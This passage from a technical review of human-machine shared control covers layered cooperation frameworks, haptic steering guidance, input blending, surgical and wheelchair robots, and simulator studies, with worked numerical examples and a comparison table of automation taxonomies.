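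*Cooperation between drivers and automation* applies Hoc's account to cars. It criticises earlier models, including Sheridan and Verplank's, for dividing roles by task and mainly according to what the machine requires. The ten-level scale does cover some coordination, such as informing the person of an action and requesting approval, but it doesn't include a machine that adapts to what the person is trying to do.

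Flemisch and colleagues distinguish two abilities that an agent needs. Know-how is the ability to control part of a process, such as braking smoothly behind a truck. Know-how-to-cooperate is the ability to work with other agents who control the same process. *Shared and cooperative control of ground and air vehicles* (Flemisch, Canpolat and colleagues, 2017) divides know-how-to-cooperate into an external part, exchanging information with other agents, and an internal part, building a model of them.

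Adaptive cruise control can have excellent know-how but very little know-how-to-cooperate. For example, it might brake perfectly behind every vehicle it detects but not show the driver whether it has detected a truck ahead. The driver has to wait to see whether the car slows down, and by then may have little time left to brake. A symbol that appears when the radar detects the truck would improve the external part of know-how-to-cooperate. A camera that detects whether the driver is looking at the road would contribute to the internal part, although the direction of a driver's gaze doesn't establish what the driver plans to do.

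*An attempt for generic concepts toward human-machine cooperation* lists three conditions for designing a cooperative decision aid: both kinds of ability, and an organisation that suits the person and the machine. For example, a program's good advice to an air traffic controller is of little use if it arrives after a colleague has dealt with the aircraft.

### The common work space

To cooperate, both agents need some shared picture of the situation. A common work space is an interface that provides this picture through vision, sound or touch. According to Flemisch and colleagues, it contains information about the process and its surroundings, and about what each agent is doing now and will do later.

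An ordinary dashboard meets only part of this description. It may show the driver that lane centring is on, but the system usually receives no information about the driver's plans until the driver operates a control. A fuller interface might display the truck the car has detected and the car's planned path, and let the driver mark the intended exit. The system could then avoid suggesting an overtaking manoeuvre 1 km before that exit.

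Whoever updates the shared picture also influences the others, who may accept the new information, question it or ask for an explanation. The operator of the seabed valve, for example, can challenge a mistaken report of "valve closed" only if the work space also shows that the handle stopped halfway.

### Three forms of cooperation

In 1991, Kjeld Schmidt distinguished three forms of cooperation according to what the agents can do and why they need each other. Flemisch and colleagues summarise them as follows:

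- In integrative cooperation, the agents have different abilities and complement each other.
- In augmentative cooperation, they have the same abilities, but one has too much to do and passes on part of the work.
- In debative cooperation, they have the same abilities and discuss a problem to find the best solution.

Closing the valve is mostly integrative cooperation. The operator identifies the right valve, and the computer controls the force, which the operator can't do over a slow link. Cruise control is closer to augmentative cooperation, because the driver could hold the speed but may prefer to focus on traffic.

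The operator and a diagnostic program could also use debative cooperation, with each judging whether the valve is closed. Suppose each is wrong once in 50 cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only one case in 2,500, and most errors produce a disagreement that they can investigate. If both rely on the same misleading resistance reading, they will tend to be wrong together, and the second opinion adds little. Debative cooperation therefore needs separate evidence as well as equal ability. It also needs enough time for discussion, as there is when the hand is holding a handle that isn't moving, but not when a tyre is rolling towards the car.

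Most real work mixes the forms of cooperation. Grislin-Le Strugeon and Millot argued in 1999 that combinations of the three forms can describe any cooperative situation. This makes the forms flexible, but a designer has to apply them to each part of a job. Describing a driver and car as cooperating "integratively" is not very informative, because the same pair may complement each other when steering and duplicate each other when watching for obstacles.

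### The four-layer framework

Flemisch and colleagues combine the task layers with this work on cooperation. In their table example, the two carriers share control on the operational layer, while the helper who calls "turn around" acts on the tactical layer. All three may also have made the strategic decision to take the table to a bus and travel with it to another city.

The fourth layer, called the cooperational layer, is for communication about the cooperation itself. One person carrying the table might say "I'll take the front" or "tell me before you put it down". These remarks affect how well the carriers work together but don't determine where the table goes. This layer runs alongside the other three because people may need to discuss who chooses the destination as well as who lifts which end. The 2017 version of the framework had only the three task layers.

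Shared control and cooperation differ in this framework. The helper cooperates without sharing physical control, and two carriers still share control when they pull in different directions and don't cooperate much. Flemisch and colleagues compare the two concepts to parts of a spear, with shared control as the tip that meets the world and cooperation on the higher layers as the shaft behind it. They expect shared control and cooperation to work best together.

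Flemisch and colleagues describe cooperativeness by listing attributes that usually accompany it, rather than by a single test. These include compatible goals, actions that each partner can predict, a way of settling conflicts, and a balance between flexibility and stability. This approach follows the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no strict definition covers everything people call a game. As a result, two engineers may disagree about whether a particular car is cooperative. Flemisch and colleagues mention a threshold below which a partner isn't cooperative enough, but they don't specify it.

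### Adding perception, cognition and response

The framework also divides each partner's work on each layer into perception, cognition and response. With three task layers and two partners, this makes 18 cells, and a diagram can show which are active.

Shared control requires at least that the person and the machine respond together, and they usually perceive together too. In broader forms of cooperation, one partner may perceive and think without responding. For example, while the car steers, the driver may watch the road and take over if something looks dangerous.

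The partners' cognition is normally connected only through the other two steps. A driver can't observe the calculation that makes the car brake, but can feel the car slow down and infer the reason. Flemisch and colleagues argue that common mental models can create a closer, indirect connection. For example, a driver who knows that the cruise control reacts late to motorcycles can anticipate what the car will do.

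Experience changes this process. In one example, the researchers apply Rasmussen's three types of behaviour to the layers. The person has learned through practice to trust the machine with operational tasks, and lets it handle them without checking or negotiating. On the tactical and strategic layers, the person still follows rules to decide who does what, because the machine is still learning to cooperate and can't yet make such decisions. Know-how-to-cooperate can therefore be automatic on one layer and deliberate on another. Automatic trust saves effort, but it becomes a risk if a software update changes how the machine behaves.

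The division of control can also change over time, and differently on each layer. Flemisch and colleagues illustrate this with two moments:

| Layer | First moment | Second moment |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The person influences but doesn't control | The person has full control, and the machine has no part |
| Tactical | The person influences but doesn't control | The person still only influences |
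| Operational | The person and the machine share control | They still share control, but in different proportions |

In a car, this might happen if the driver switched off the navigation system and chose a different route, while the car continued to plan its own lane changes and both partners kept steering. A single level of automation couldn't describe this change, because the driver gained control of the route but not the manoeuvres. The framework allows a different combination of shared and traded control on each layer. Lundberg and Johansson's Joint Control Framework tracks such changes in more detail.

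The proportions in the table are harder to interpret than they look. Suppose the driver applies 3 newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel. If the motor applies 1 newton-metre in the same direction, the driver supplies 75% of the total. If the motor applies it in the opposite direction, the net torque is 2 newton-metres, and the same calculation gives the driver 150% and the motor minus 50%. A percentage of control needs a definition that also works when the partners act against each other, and the framework doesn't include one.

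Marie-Pierre Pacaux-Lemoine and Frank Flemisch presented a companion model in 2019 that crosses the strategic, tactical and operational layers with the four stages of Parasuraman and colleagues. The main practical difference is that it splits cognition into two stages, analysing information and selecting an action. The split matters when a machine can analyse a situation but has no authority to act on it. A blind-spot warning, for instance, detects a car and indicates that a lane change would be dangerous, but leaves the choice to the driver.

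The meanings of "horizontal" and "vertical" vary in the literature on extending shared control. Pacaux-Lemoine and Makoto Itoh call cooperation between layers a horizontal extension, and the inclusion of stages other than action a vertical one. Flemisch and colleagues had earlier used "vertical" for cooperation between one person and one machine, and "horizontal" for cooperation between several human-machine systems.

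### The overtaking car in a grid

The grid below applies the layers and the four stages to the motorway car with cruise control and lane centring, just before the driver passes the truck. Steering and speed have separate rows because the driver and the car share them differently.

| Layer | Gathering information | Analysing it | Selecting an action | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic: reaching the exit on time | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver, through the manoeuvres below |
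| Tactical: passing the truck | Driver, using the mirrors | Driver | Driver | Driver steers, and cruise control accelerates |
| Operational: steering | Both, with eyes and camera | Both | Both | Both within the lane, but only the driver across the line |
| Operational: speed | Car, with the driver watching | Car, with the driver watching | Car, within the driver's settings | Car, unless the driver uses a pedal |
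| Cooperational: who steers | Both: the driver feels the wheel, and the car detects the indicator | Driver, while the car applies a fixed rule | Driver, while the car applies a fixed rule | Both: the driver indicates, and lane centring pauses |

The car does a great deal on the operational layer and almost nothing on the strategic one, a difference that neither the label "Level 2" nor an average across the rows shows. When the car crosses the line, every entry in the steering row changes to "driver", but the top two rows stay the same.

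When the markings beside the truck wear away, lane centring switches off and the driver becomes responsible for every cell in the grid's steering row. The danger depends on whether the driver notices the change, which belongs to the cooperational row. A driver who doesn't notice may relax their grip instead of continuing to steer, because they expect help that is no longer there.

The "Carrying it out" column fits the layers poorly, because the driver carries out a strategic decision by making tactical ones, and a tactical decision by steering and using the pedals. Carrying out a decision on the upper layers is therefore partly the same work as on the layers below, and counting cells to measure the driver's contribution would count some of that work twice.

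### When one push belongs to several layers

If the driver starts to pull out without indicating, lane centring turns the wheel back towards the middle of the lane. This correction is operational because it moves the car. It also has a cooperational effect because the driver feels through the wheel that the system is still steering and that the manoeuvre conflicts with it. If the driver turns the wheel harder against the correction, that single movement steers the car, begins a tactical manoeuvre and overrules the system.

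Flemisch and colleagues' 2017 overview describes an accelerator pedal with the same property. When the car approaches a place where a pedestrian could step out from behind an obstacle, the pedal guides the driver towards a lower speed. The overview places this slowing on both the tactical and operational layers. In the table example, the helper's call of "you first" would also be hard to place on a single layer, because it selects a manoeuvre and assigns roles to the carriers.

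The 2019 framework can accommodate these cases because its cooperational layer runs across the others. Flemisch and colleagues also acknowledge that perception, cognition and response are more closely connected than their diagram shows, particularly when people act through touch, as when a person gripping a table feels and moves it with the same hands.

The layers are therefore better understood as different effects of an action than as categories of separate actions. Engineers can sometimes separate these effects. For example, a vibrating steering wheel can warn the driver without turning the car. In a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, a computer can turn the car without moving the driver's hands. With ordinary lane centring, though, designers can't adjust the two effects independently, so a gentler push on the steering wheel is easier to overrule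 but also easier to miss.

This is a problem for systems that settle conflicts layer by layer. Altendorf and colleagues describe arbitration, a fast negotiation between the driver and the automation, with separate units for choosing a manoeuvre, adjusting the path and controlling the vehicle. A driver's push on the wheel could be relevant to all three. If the system treats it as a steering correction when the driver means to change lanes, it may keep pulling the car back, so that a small misunderstanding leaves the driver and the automation steering against each other.

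### Predictions or a vocabulary

Much of the four-layer framework is a proposal about how to use words. No experiment can refute its working hypothesis that shared control can be understood as cooperation on the control layer, although other researchers may find this usage inconvenient. Flemisch and colleagues say that they are far from a single concept of shared and cooperative control, and that they are structuring the choices and effects designers need to consider.

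A common vocabulary has some value in a field with so many overlapping terms. GRAISyHM, a French research network on human-machine systems, proposed a session for a 2019 conference to clarify and align these terms. The proposal described layers of cooperation as something the different approaches had in common. Flemisch and colleagues show that researchers have also applied the layered framework to modelling what drivers value, to patterns of communication and to nudges that influence drivers' decisions. This flexibility is convenient, but it also means that the framework rules out very little.

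Experiments could test some of the paper's claims. One is that drivers who stay physically connected to the steering need less time to regain control than drivers who have only been watching. This claim comes from research on touch and doesn't depend on there being four layers.

The comparison with a spear suggests a more distinctive prediction, that shared steering should help more when the driver and the car also agree on the manoeuvre. An experiment could test this with four groups of drivers: one with shared steering, one with a display on which the driver and the car agree on the next lane change, one with both, and one with neither. If shared steering reduced errors equally with and without the display, the experiment would provide no evidence that cooperation on the tactical layer makes cooperation on the operational layer more effective. If shared steering reduced errors only when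 drivers also had the display, engineers would have a reason to design the steering and the display together.

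## Shared, traded and supervisory control

Sheridan and Verplank gave the original definition of shared control in 1978. A person and a computer share control if they work on the same task at the same time, and trade control if they work on it at different times. The driver and the lane-centring system in the motorway example do both.

Ferrell and Sheridan introduced supervisory control in 1967 for operating distant robots. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe operators who set a computer's starting conditions, adjust it from time to time and receive information from it. The computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and motors. In a second, broader form, the computer interprets data for the operator's display and turns the operator's commands into detailed actions.

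A robot arm that Thurston Brooks programmed at MIT in the late 1970s is an example of the narrower form. The operator placed the robot's hand on a nut and started a stored program. The computer gripped the nut, turned it half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a limit, meaning the nut was still on the bolt, the computer moved the hand back and repeated the cycle. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control handle. By then the handle and the arm might be in different positions, and the system had to realign them before the operator could continue.

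### Where the definitions disagree

Abbink, Carlson and colleagues (2018), in *A Topology of Shared Control Systems*, wrote a stricter definition of shared control to cover cars, surgery and brain-controlled devices. It has four conditions:

- The person and the robot act at the same time, which excludes traded control.
- Both take part in a cycle of perceiving and acting, which excludes warnings and decision aids.
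- The task is dynamic, so the situation changes as they work.
- Either of them could do the task alone "under ideal circumstances", which excludes stability control that reacts faster than any driver. (J3016 also leaves out stability control, but because it intervenes only for a moment.)

The last condition is hard to apply. Someone who can't move their arms or legs couldn't drive an ordinary wheelchair, but the paper counts brain-controlled wheelchairs as shared control. That makes sense if ideal circumstances include a perfect reading of the user's brain signals. But if the definition allows for perfect equipment, it could also allow for a driver with perfect reflexes, and then stability control would count as shared control after all.

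Researchers also disagree about whether sharing requires physical contact. Wada (2019), in *Simultaneous Achievement of Driver Assistance and Skill Development*, reserves the term for a person and a system that perform one operational task through one control, such as a steering wheel. Abbink and colleagues also apply it to decisions and plans. In the four-layer framework, the term refers to physical control unless a writer explicitly extends it.

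Researchers also disagree about whether control is shared when the human and the machine each do a different part of the job. Marcano, Díaz and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles*, report that Toshiyuki Inagaki counts it as sharing when the driver steers and the machine works the pedals, but that most researchers don't. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, call a similar arrangement "task-level" shared control.

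| Arrangement | Sheridan and Verplank | Abbink and colleagues | Wada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and lane centring both turn the wheel | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| A wheelchair combines its user's brain signals with its own sensor readings to choose a turn | Shared | Shared | Not shared |
| The driver steers and cruise control handles the speed | Shared only if driving counts as one task | Not shared | Not shared |
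| Stability control brakes one wheel during a skid | Shared | Not shared | Not shared |

Wang and colleagues also mistakenly swap the original definitions of shared and traded control, describing traded control as the case in which the human and the machine are active at the same time. The rest of their review uses "shared" in the usual way.

Researchers also disagree about how to classify supervisory control. Sheridan and Verplank treated sharing and trading as two ways of working within it. The four-layer framework classifies it as a special form of traded control, which can occur on any task layer. This fits Brooks's robot arm, where control passed to the computer and back. It fits less well when a driver raises the cruise control's set speed by 10 km/h, because the driver adjusts the machine without taking over from it. Supervisory control is probably best treated as a separate category,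 because it describes the person's role, whereas sharing and trading describe who acts when. For example, a driver can supervise the speed while sharing control of the steering.

### When to share and when to trade

Abbink and colleagues add three axioms, which are closer to design advice than to mathematical axioms. First, each partner should directly perceive how the other is changing its intended action, without waiting for the vehicle to respond. For example, a driver feels a push from lane centring before the car moves sideways. Second, designers should model the machine's actions on human behaviour to keep conflicts rare. Third, when a conflict does occur, the person needs enough time and ability to influence what the machine does.

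Another axiom is that sharing control adds most to safety when conditions can quickly move outside the range the machine was designed for and the person has to respond fast. It adds most to performance when the person's ability is the main limit and the machine makes up for it. But according to the paper, trading control may be better if the machine can recognise every situation that needs a person and give plenty of warning, because the person can safely attend to something else until then.

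The remaining axiom is that researchers should test a system outside the conditions it was designed for as well as within them. Abbink and colleagues admit that they and other groups had mostly tested each system on the task it was built to support. They had also usually compared shared control with unaided driving rather than with traded control.

One exception is a study in heavy traffic on expressways around Minneapolis and Saint Paul. It compared adaptive cruise control with a haptic accelerator pedal, which pushes back against the driver's foot as the car nears the one ahead. Drivers had to switch the cruise control back on each time their speed fell below 40 mph, and had to brake themselves whenever the car needed to decelerate at more than 2.5 m/s². They preferred the pedal, mainly because the repeated switching annoyed them. The result supports shared control only in dense traffic,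 because the cruise control would rarely have switched off on an empty motorway.

In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) argue both sides and reach a similar compromise. They conclude that traded control works better in simple surroundings and shared control in moderately complex ones.

### Haptic shared control, step by step

Abbink, Mulder and Boer (2011), in *Haptic shared control*, describe a way of sharing in which the person and the machine both apply force to the same control. Only the control's resulting position affects the vehicle. For steering, the process runs as follows:

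1. Sensors measure the car's position on the road. One system from Delft University of Technology predicted where the car would be 0.7 seconds later, which is about 23 metres ahead at 120 km/h, and calculated how far that was from the intended path.
2. The computer works out the steering angle that would correct the error.
3. A motor applies a torque to the wheel in proportion to the difference between this target angle and the wheel's actual angle.
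4. The driver feels the torque and can go along with it, stay relaxed, or stiffen their arms and resist.
5. The wheel's angle turns the car, and the sensors measure again.

The torque in the third step follows the equation for a spring:

τₘ = Kₘ(θₘ − θ)

Here τₘ is the motor's torque, θₘ is the target angle, θ is the wheel's actual angle, and Kₘ is the stiffness of the guidance. Suppose Kₘ is 0.2 newton-metres per degree, the target is 10° left and the wheel is at 4° left. The motor applies 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 newton-metres to the left. This torque falls to zero if the driver lets the wheel reach the target, and rises to 2 newton-metres if the driver turns the wheel back to straight ahead.

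The driver's arms also act roughly like a spring, with a stiffness Kₕ around the angle θₕ that the driver wants. Leaving out friction and the tyres' own pull, the wheel comes to rest where the two torques cancel:

θ = (Kₕθₕ + Kₘθₘ) / (Kₕ + Kₘ)

Suppose the driver wants to go straight (0°) and the machine's target is still 10°. If the driver's arms are as stiff as the guidance, at 0.2, the wheel settles at 5°. If the driver tenses their arms to a stiffness of 0.8, it settles at 2°. The main attraction of the method is that the driver can reduce the machine's influence in this way without pressing a button.

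Abbink and colleagues call the stiffness of the guidance its level of haptic authority. A very stiff wheel follows the machine's target closely but is hard to overrule, and a very soft one gives little help. The 2011 paper found that most designers had set the stiffness by trial and error. The driver can always overrule the guidance if the motor's torque never exceeds what the driver can produce.

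The stiffness can also change with the danger. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.6 near the edge of the lane, the same 6° difference produces 3.6 newton-metres of torque instead of 1.2. Lowering the stiffness gradually could hand the steering back to the driver. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, studied haptic shared control for such transitions.

### Blending two commands

A machine can also share control without pushing on anything the person holds. In input blending, a computer combines the two commands and sends the result to the vehicle:

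u = αuₕ + (1 − α)uₘ

The combined command is αuₕ + (1 − α)uₘ, where uₕ is the human's command, uₘ is the machine's, and α is the weight given to the human's command, from 0 to 1. Suppose that, in a car with no mechanical link between the steering wheel and the road wheels, the driver's command is 10°, the machine's is 5° and α is 0.6. The combined command is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8°.

Wang and colleagues use λ for the human's share of control, while Marcano and colleagues use it for the machine's. A λ of 0.8 therefore means that the driver has most of the control in the first review and that the machine does in the second, so readers have to check whose share a paper reports.

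Marcano and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't apply to torques in a conventional car, because two torques on one wheel simply add. It does describe the resting angle in the spring example, with α equal to Kₕ / (Kₕ + Kₘ). If Kₕ is 0.8 and Kₘ is 0.2, the driver's share is 80%. The driver sets this share by tensing or relaxing their arms, whereas in input blending a computer sets it.

This difference determines whether the driver or the computer has final control of the steering. In a mechanically linked car, the driver can override the motor by pushing hard enough. In a car without the link, the computer produces the final command, however hard the driver turns the wheel. If the computer's share of the steering keeps changing, the same movement of the steering wheel turns the car by different amounts, and the driver has to keep relearning how the car responds. The driver also can't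 feel the computer's contribution unless designers add feedback. Blending without feedback therefore conflicts with Abbink and colleagues' own rule that each partner should directly perceive the other's influence, although they still class it as shared control.

### When the average hits the obstacle

Suppose a crate 2 metres wide is lying in the road, and the car is 1.8 metres wide. The car misses the crate if its middle passes at least 1.9 metres to either side of the crate's middle. The driver steers for a safe path 2.5 metres to the left, and the machine steers for an equally safe path 2.5 metres to the right.

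Blending two safe commands is safe only if every command between them is also safe. If α is 0.5, the two commands cancel and the car drives straight into the crate. If the car's sideways movement is proportional to the blended command, it passes 2.5 × (1 − 2α) metres to the right of the crate's middle (negative values mean left), so it hits the crate for any α between 0.12 and 0.88.

Haptic shared control doesn't remove the problem, because the wheel still settles midway when the driver and the automation steer toward different angles with equal stiffness. The driver can feel the opposition and push harder, but that takes effort and time. In a 2005 experiment by Griffiths and Gillespie, haptic guidance improved lane following by at least 30% and reduced visual demand by about 29%. But when the researchers put obstacles in the middle of the guided path, drivers with guidance worked harder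 and hit more of them than drivers without it.

### Settling the conflict

The simplest remedy is to follow one command and ignore the other. This avoids a fatal average of the two commands, but the system must then decide whose to follow, and it trades control at the moment when a sudden change is most confusing.

Researchers at Delft designed a system that let the driver choose which side of an obstacle to pass. When an obstacle appeared ahead, the system reduced the steering wheel's stiffness around the angle that led into it. In very urgent cases the stiffness became negative, so the wheel pushed away from the collision course in whichever direction the driver began to turn. With a stiffness of −0.1 newton-metres per degree around straight ahead, for instance, a driver who turns 3° to the left feels 0.3 newton-metres of help towards the left. The system then guided the car along the path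 on the chosen side. In a driving simulator, the design reduced crashes and steering effort compared with unaided driving, and drivers responded at least 100 milliseconds sooner, the time a car takes to travel 3.3 metres at 120 km/h.

For ordinary lane changes, the same laboratory gave the system a path in each lane. The driver had to steer against slight resistance between the paths before the guidance switched to the new lane. Using the indicator reduced this resistance. For drivers who forget to indicate, this works better than the motorway car's fixed rule, which pauses lane centring only when the indicator is on.

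A system must detect conflicts before it can settle them. Wada multiplies each partner's torque by the car's sideways speed and averages the result over a short period. If the driver applies 3 newton-metres to the left, the motor applies 1 to the right, and the car is moving left at 0.5 metres a second, the driver scores 1.5 and the motor −0.5, which means the driver is leading and the motor is opposing them. If both scores are positive, the driver is leading and the motor is helping. The measure is less informative when the motor leads, because Wada finds it difficult to tell whether the driver is accepting the motor's steering or resisting it.

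Designers can also try to prevent conflicts by predicting what the driver will do. Some methods in Wang and colleagues' review use game theory, which treats the driver and the machine as two players whose best moves depend on each other. Marcano and colleagues found that including a model of the driver in the controller helped reduce conflicts at the steering wheel. The benefit depends on how well the model fits the person driving. If the model predicts that the driver will swerve left but the driver swerves right, the controller will make the conflict worse.

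### Tight, loose and secured rein

The H-mode is a way of sharing and trading control modelled on riding a horse. Frank Flemisch introduced the comparison in 2003, in joint work between NASA and the German Aerospace Center. A rider can direct the horse closely with a tight rein, or loosen the rein and let the horse find its own way. Even with a loose rein, the rider still feels the horse's movements and can take a firmer hold.

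| Mode | Human's and machine's share | Nearest SAE level | In a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight rein | About 80% and 20% | 1 | The driver does most of the steering and feels light guidance |
| Loose rein | About 20% and 80% | 2 | The machine does most of the steering and the driver stays in contact |
| Secured rein | 0% and 100% | 3 or 4 | The machine drives |

In a version for aircraft, the controls were stiffer around the machine's target in loose rein than in tight rein. A pilot who kept pushing firmly in loose rein switched the system to tight rein. The pilot could therefore change mode by continuing an action already under way, but might also do so by accident when bracing against turbulence.

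It isn't obvious what the "80%" measures. The driver's share of the total stiffness works better than their share of the torque, which can't be right because the two partners' opposing torques are equal in both modes when the wheel is at rest. If the driver's arms have a stiffness of 0.8, the driver's share is 80% with a guidance stiffness of 0.2 and 20% with one of 3.2. But if the driver relaxes to 0.2 in tight rein, their share falls to 50% without any change of mode.

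Counting decisions instead would require deciding whether choosing a lane counts as much as correcting the steering by one degree. The percentages are therefore best read as rough design intentions that rank the modes. The 100% for secured rein also needs qualifying, because at Level 3 the person still has to take over when the machine signals them to.

### Sharing control with robots

Operators of remote and surgical robots can share control through virtual fixtures, which are walls and guides created in software that the operator feels through the controls. Some fixtures keep a tool out of a forbidden region, and others pull it along a desired path. A simple forbidden-region fixture applies no force until the tool crosses the boundary, then pushes back in proportion to how far the tool has crossed. With a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimetre, a tool 1.5 millimetres past the boundary meets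 a force of 3 newtons. In Louis Rosenberg's early experiments, published in 1993, a spring-like fixture of this kind improved operators' performance by up to 70%.

Two robots for joint replacement illustrate the difference between supervisory and shared control. With ROBODOC, the surgeon plans the shape of the cavity for the implant, and the robot mills the bone by itself while the surgeon monitors it and can stop it. With the RIO arm, the surgeon moves the cutting tool by hand and feels resistance only when the tool starts to leave the planned area. Bone suits both methods because it hardly changes shape between the scan and the operation. Soft tissue changes shape more, so a fixture based on an old scan may be in the wrong place. For retinal surgery, researchers have therefore generated fixtures from live microscope video.

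Surgical robots can also use input blending. In experimental systems for operating on a beating heart, the robot's tool follows the heartbeat while the surgeon works on a picture in which the heart appears still. The robot adds its corrections to the surgeon's movements without the surgeon feeling them. These hidden corrections are useful as long as the tracking works, but if it fails, the picture of a still heart could conceal the failure.

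Policy blending applies the same formula to robot arms whose software has to infer the operator's goal. If two bottles stand on a table and the operator pushes a joystick towards the left one, the software estimates how likely each bottle is to be the target, calculates a movement towards the likelier one, and blends it with the operator's. The software's share grows with its confidence in the target. Under one simple rule, this share is twice the likelier bottle's probability, minus one, so it is zero when the bottles are equally likely and 80% when that probability is 90%.

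If the operator wants the right-hand bottle, the machine now supplies 80% of the command, directed toward the wrong bottle. The operator's correction has little effect on the arm, but it is strong evidence about the goal, so the software should immediately lower its estimate of the probability that the wrong bottle is the target. This works only if the software bases its estimate on the joystick input and not on the arm's movement. Otherwise it would treat its own contribution to the movement as evidence that its guess was right.

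Brain-controlled wheelchairs need a different kind of sharing because many of their users can't push against a control. The chair combines its sensor data with brain signals read through the scalp, a slow and often inaccurate method. Abbink and colleagues list three ways to combine the two. In gating, a signal from one side lets the other take control, which they don't count as sharing. In fusion, both signals contribute to the command, for example through a weighted sum. In regulation, one signal changes how much help the chair gives.

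The wheelchair and its user usually share control over which manoeuvre to make, rather than over each small movement. The wheelchair has to announce a turn early enough for the user to object, because the user can't feel the decision the way a driver feels torque on the steering wheel. Some systems can also detect a characteristic brain signal that occurs when the user notices a wrong action. Abbink and colleagues found that sharing control improved speed and safety and reduced effort, but they found no study testing such a device at or beyond the limits of its intended task.

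### What haptic guidance costs drivers

Petermeijer, Abbink and de Winter (2015), in *Should Drivers Be Operating Within an Automation-Free Bandwidth?*, compared guidance that is always on with guidance that starts only when the driver strays. Thirty-two people each drove five trials in a simulator:

- without guidance
- with guidance only when the car was more than 0.5 metres off course
- with guidance that started at the same point but continued until the car was back in the middle of the lane
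- with continuous guidance
- with continuous guidance of double strength

All four kinds of guidance prevented errors larger than 0.7 metres. Continuous guidance kept the car closer to the middle, especially at double strength. Drivers were more satisfied with the normal-strength continuous version than with the simplest version that started at 0.5 metres. But when the researchers switched off the guidance without warning towards the end of each trial, only the two continuous versions caused short-lived after-effects. Drivers' torques also varied more with continuous guidance, which suggests that drivers sometimes fought it.

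Drivers may also use the extra safety margin to drive faster. In *Does haptic steering guidance instigate speeding?*, Melman, de Winter and Abbink (2017) had 24 people drive a simulated car 1.8 metres wide along a curving lane 2.2 metres wide, which left 20 centimetres on each side. Continuous guidance raised their average speed by 7 km/h compared with unaided driving. Speed did not rise significantly with guidance that started only when the car was about to stray too far, or with guidance that faded out between 125 and 130 km/h. Fading removes the incentive to speed, but drivers who speed anyway lose the help.

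In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) tested what happens when either the driver or the automation fails. They counted how many obstacles the car hit in a simulator under five conditions, including one where the driver took over by pressing a button, one where the automation took over when it predicted a collision, and haptic shared control, where drivers shifted authority by tensing or relaxing their muscles. Sharing control reduced hits when either the driver or the automation failed, but caused some hits when neither had failed, because the two sometimes disagreed. Haptic shared control did best overall. Whether the benefit of sharing control outweighs the extra hits depends on how often one of them fails on real roads.

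Zwaan, Petermeijer and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive steering wheel stiffness in driving with Haptic Shared Control* that stiffer guidance improves driving performance but increases conflict torques during these disagreements and makes drivers less willing to accept the system.

These experiments cover short periods in simulators, so they can't show whether drivers lose skills or come to rely on the guidance over months. Studies of learning give some reason for concern, because guidance of constant strength can hinder learning a movement. But Wada describes a haptic system for reverse parking that improved drivers' performance while it was on and left them more skilled afterwards. He suggests adjusting the help so that the task stays manageable but still requires effort.

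### Choosing the machine's share automatically

Many systems set the driver's share of control, α, with a fixed rule based on danger or the driver's condition or effort. One possible rule uses the time left before the car crosses the lane marking. The driver might have full control (α = 1) when more than 2 seconds remain, with α falling linearly from there to 0.2 at half a second. At 1.25 seconds, α would be 0.6.

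This rule helps a driver who is falling asleep, but it hinders one who is deliberately crossing the marking to avoid a loose tyre, because it takes away most of their control mid-manoeuvre. Time to the marking is the same in both cases, so the system needs separate evidence of what the driver is doing, such as where they are looking or how firmly they are steering. Most of the systems that Marcano and colleagues reviewed had been tested only in simulators, where researchers decide in advance which manoeuvre is correct.

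*Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* presents a design-stage method for working out which actions the machine must have available to keep the car safe with a particular kind of driver, rather than adjusting a percentage. Each set of permitted actions is one level of automation. For example, a car that detects inattention early may need only a slight alert, while one that detects it late may also need to brake.

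The method starts with a simulated driver built on a general computer model of human thinking that works in 50-millisecond steps. A learning program feeds this driver different situations, records the responses and builds a much simpler model with a limited number of states. The designers then set up a game between the automation, which can use only its permitted actions, and the driver and surroundings, which can do anything their models allow. Software searches for a strategy for the automation that never leads to an unsafe state. If none exists, the designers can give the automation more actions or learn a more detailed model of the driver.

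This is more demanding than a rule with a hand-picked threshold, since a strategy has to work against every response in the model, including rare ones. But the proof of safety applies only to the simplified driver that the model describes. If a real driver brakes where the learned model allows only steering, the guarantee no longer holds. The researchers propose running each strategy against the full simulated driver and using any failures to improve the model. They had not yet done this in their case study, a simplified driving scenario without human participants.

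## The same systems classified by each model

The first of the four systems compared here is the motorway car, which overtakes a truck with cruise control and lane centring on. The second is the robot arm that closes a valve on the seabed. The third is a car with haptic lane guidance. The driver steers and works the pedals throughout, while a motor gently turns the wheel towards the middle of the lane. The fourth is a driverless taxi that contacts a remote assistant when it can't work out how to continue.

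A dagger marks a cell that two competent people could fill in differently.

| Model | Motorway car | Car with haptic guidance | Driverless taxi | Seabed arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 2, or 1 while crossing the line | 1† | 4 | Not applicable |
| Ten-level scale (1978) | Whether to pass: 1. Keeping the gap: 7† | Steering: no level fits | Ordinary lane change: 7 to 9†. Passing a parked van: 5† | When to start turning: 1. When to stop: 7 |
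| Stages the machine automates highly | All four for speed | None | All four, until it needs an answer | All four for stopping, only the last for starting |
| Endsley and Kaber | Steering: 2. Speed: 3 | Steering: 2 | Alone: 10. With permission: 7 | Guiding the hand: 2. Turning the handle: 3 |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers | Steering: 3. Speed: 4 | Steering: 3 | 7 | Guiding the hand: 2. Turning the handle: 4 |
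| Form of the person's command | Steering: augmented. Speed: parametric | Augmented | Goal-oriented | Guiding the hand: augmented. Turning the handle: goal-oriented |
| Layers on which the machine acts | Operational† | Operational | Operational, tactical and most of the strategic | Operational |
| Sharing or trading | Shared within the lane, traded at the line | Shared | Supervisory† | Traded, under supervision |

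### The disputed cells

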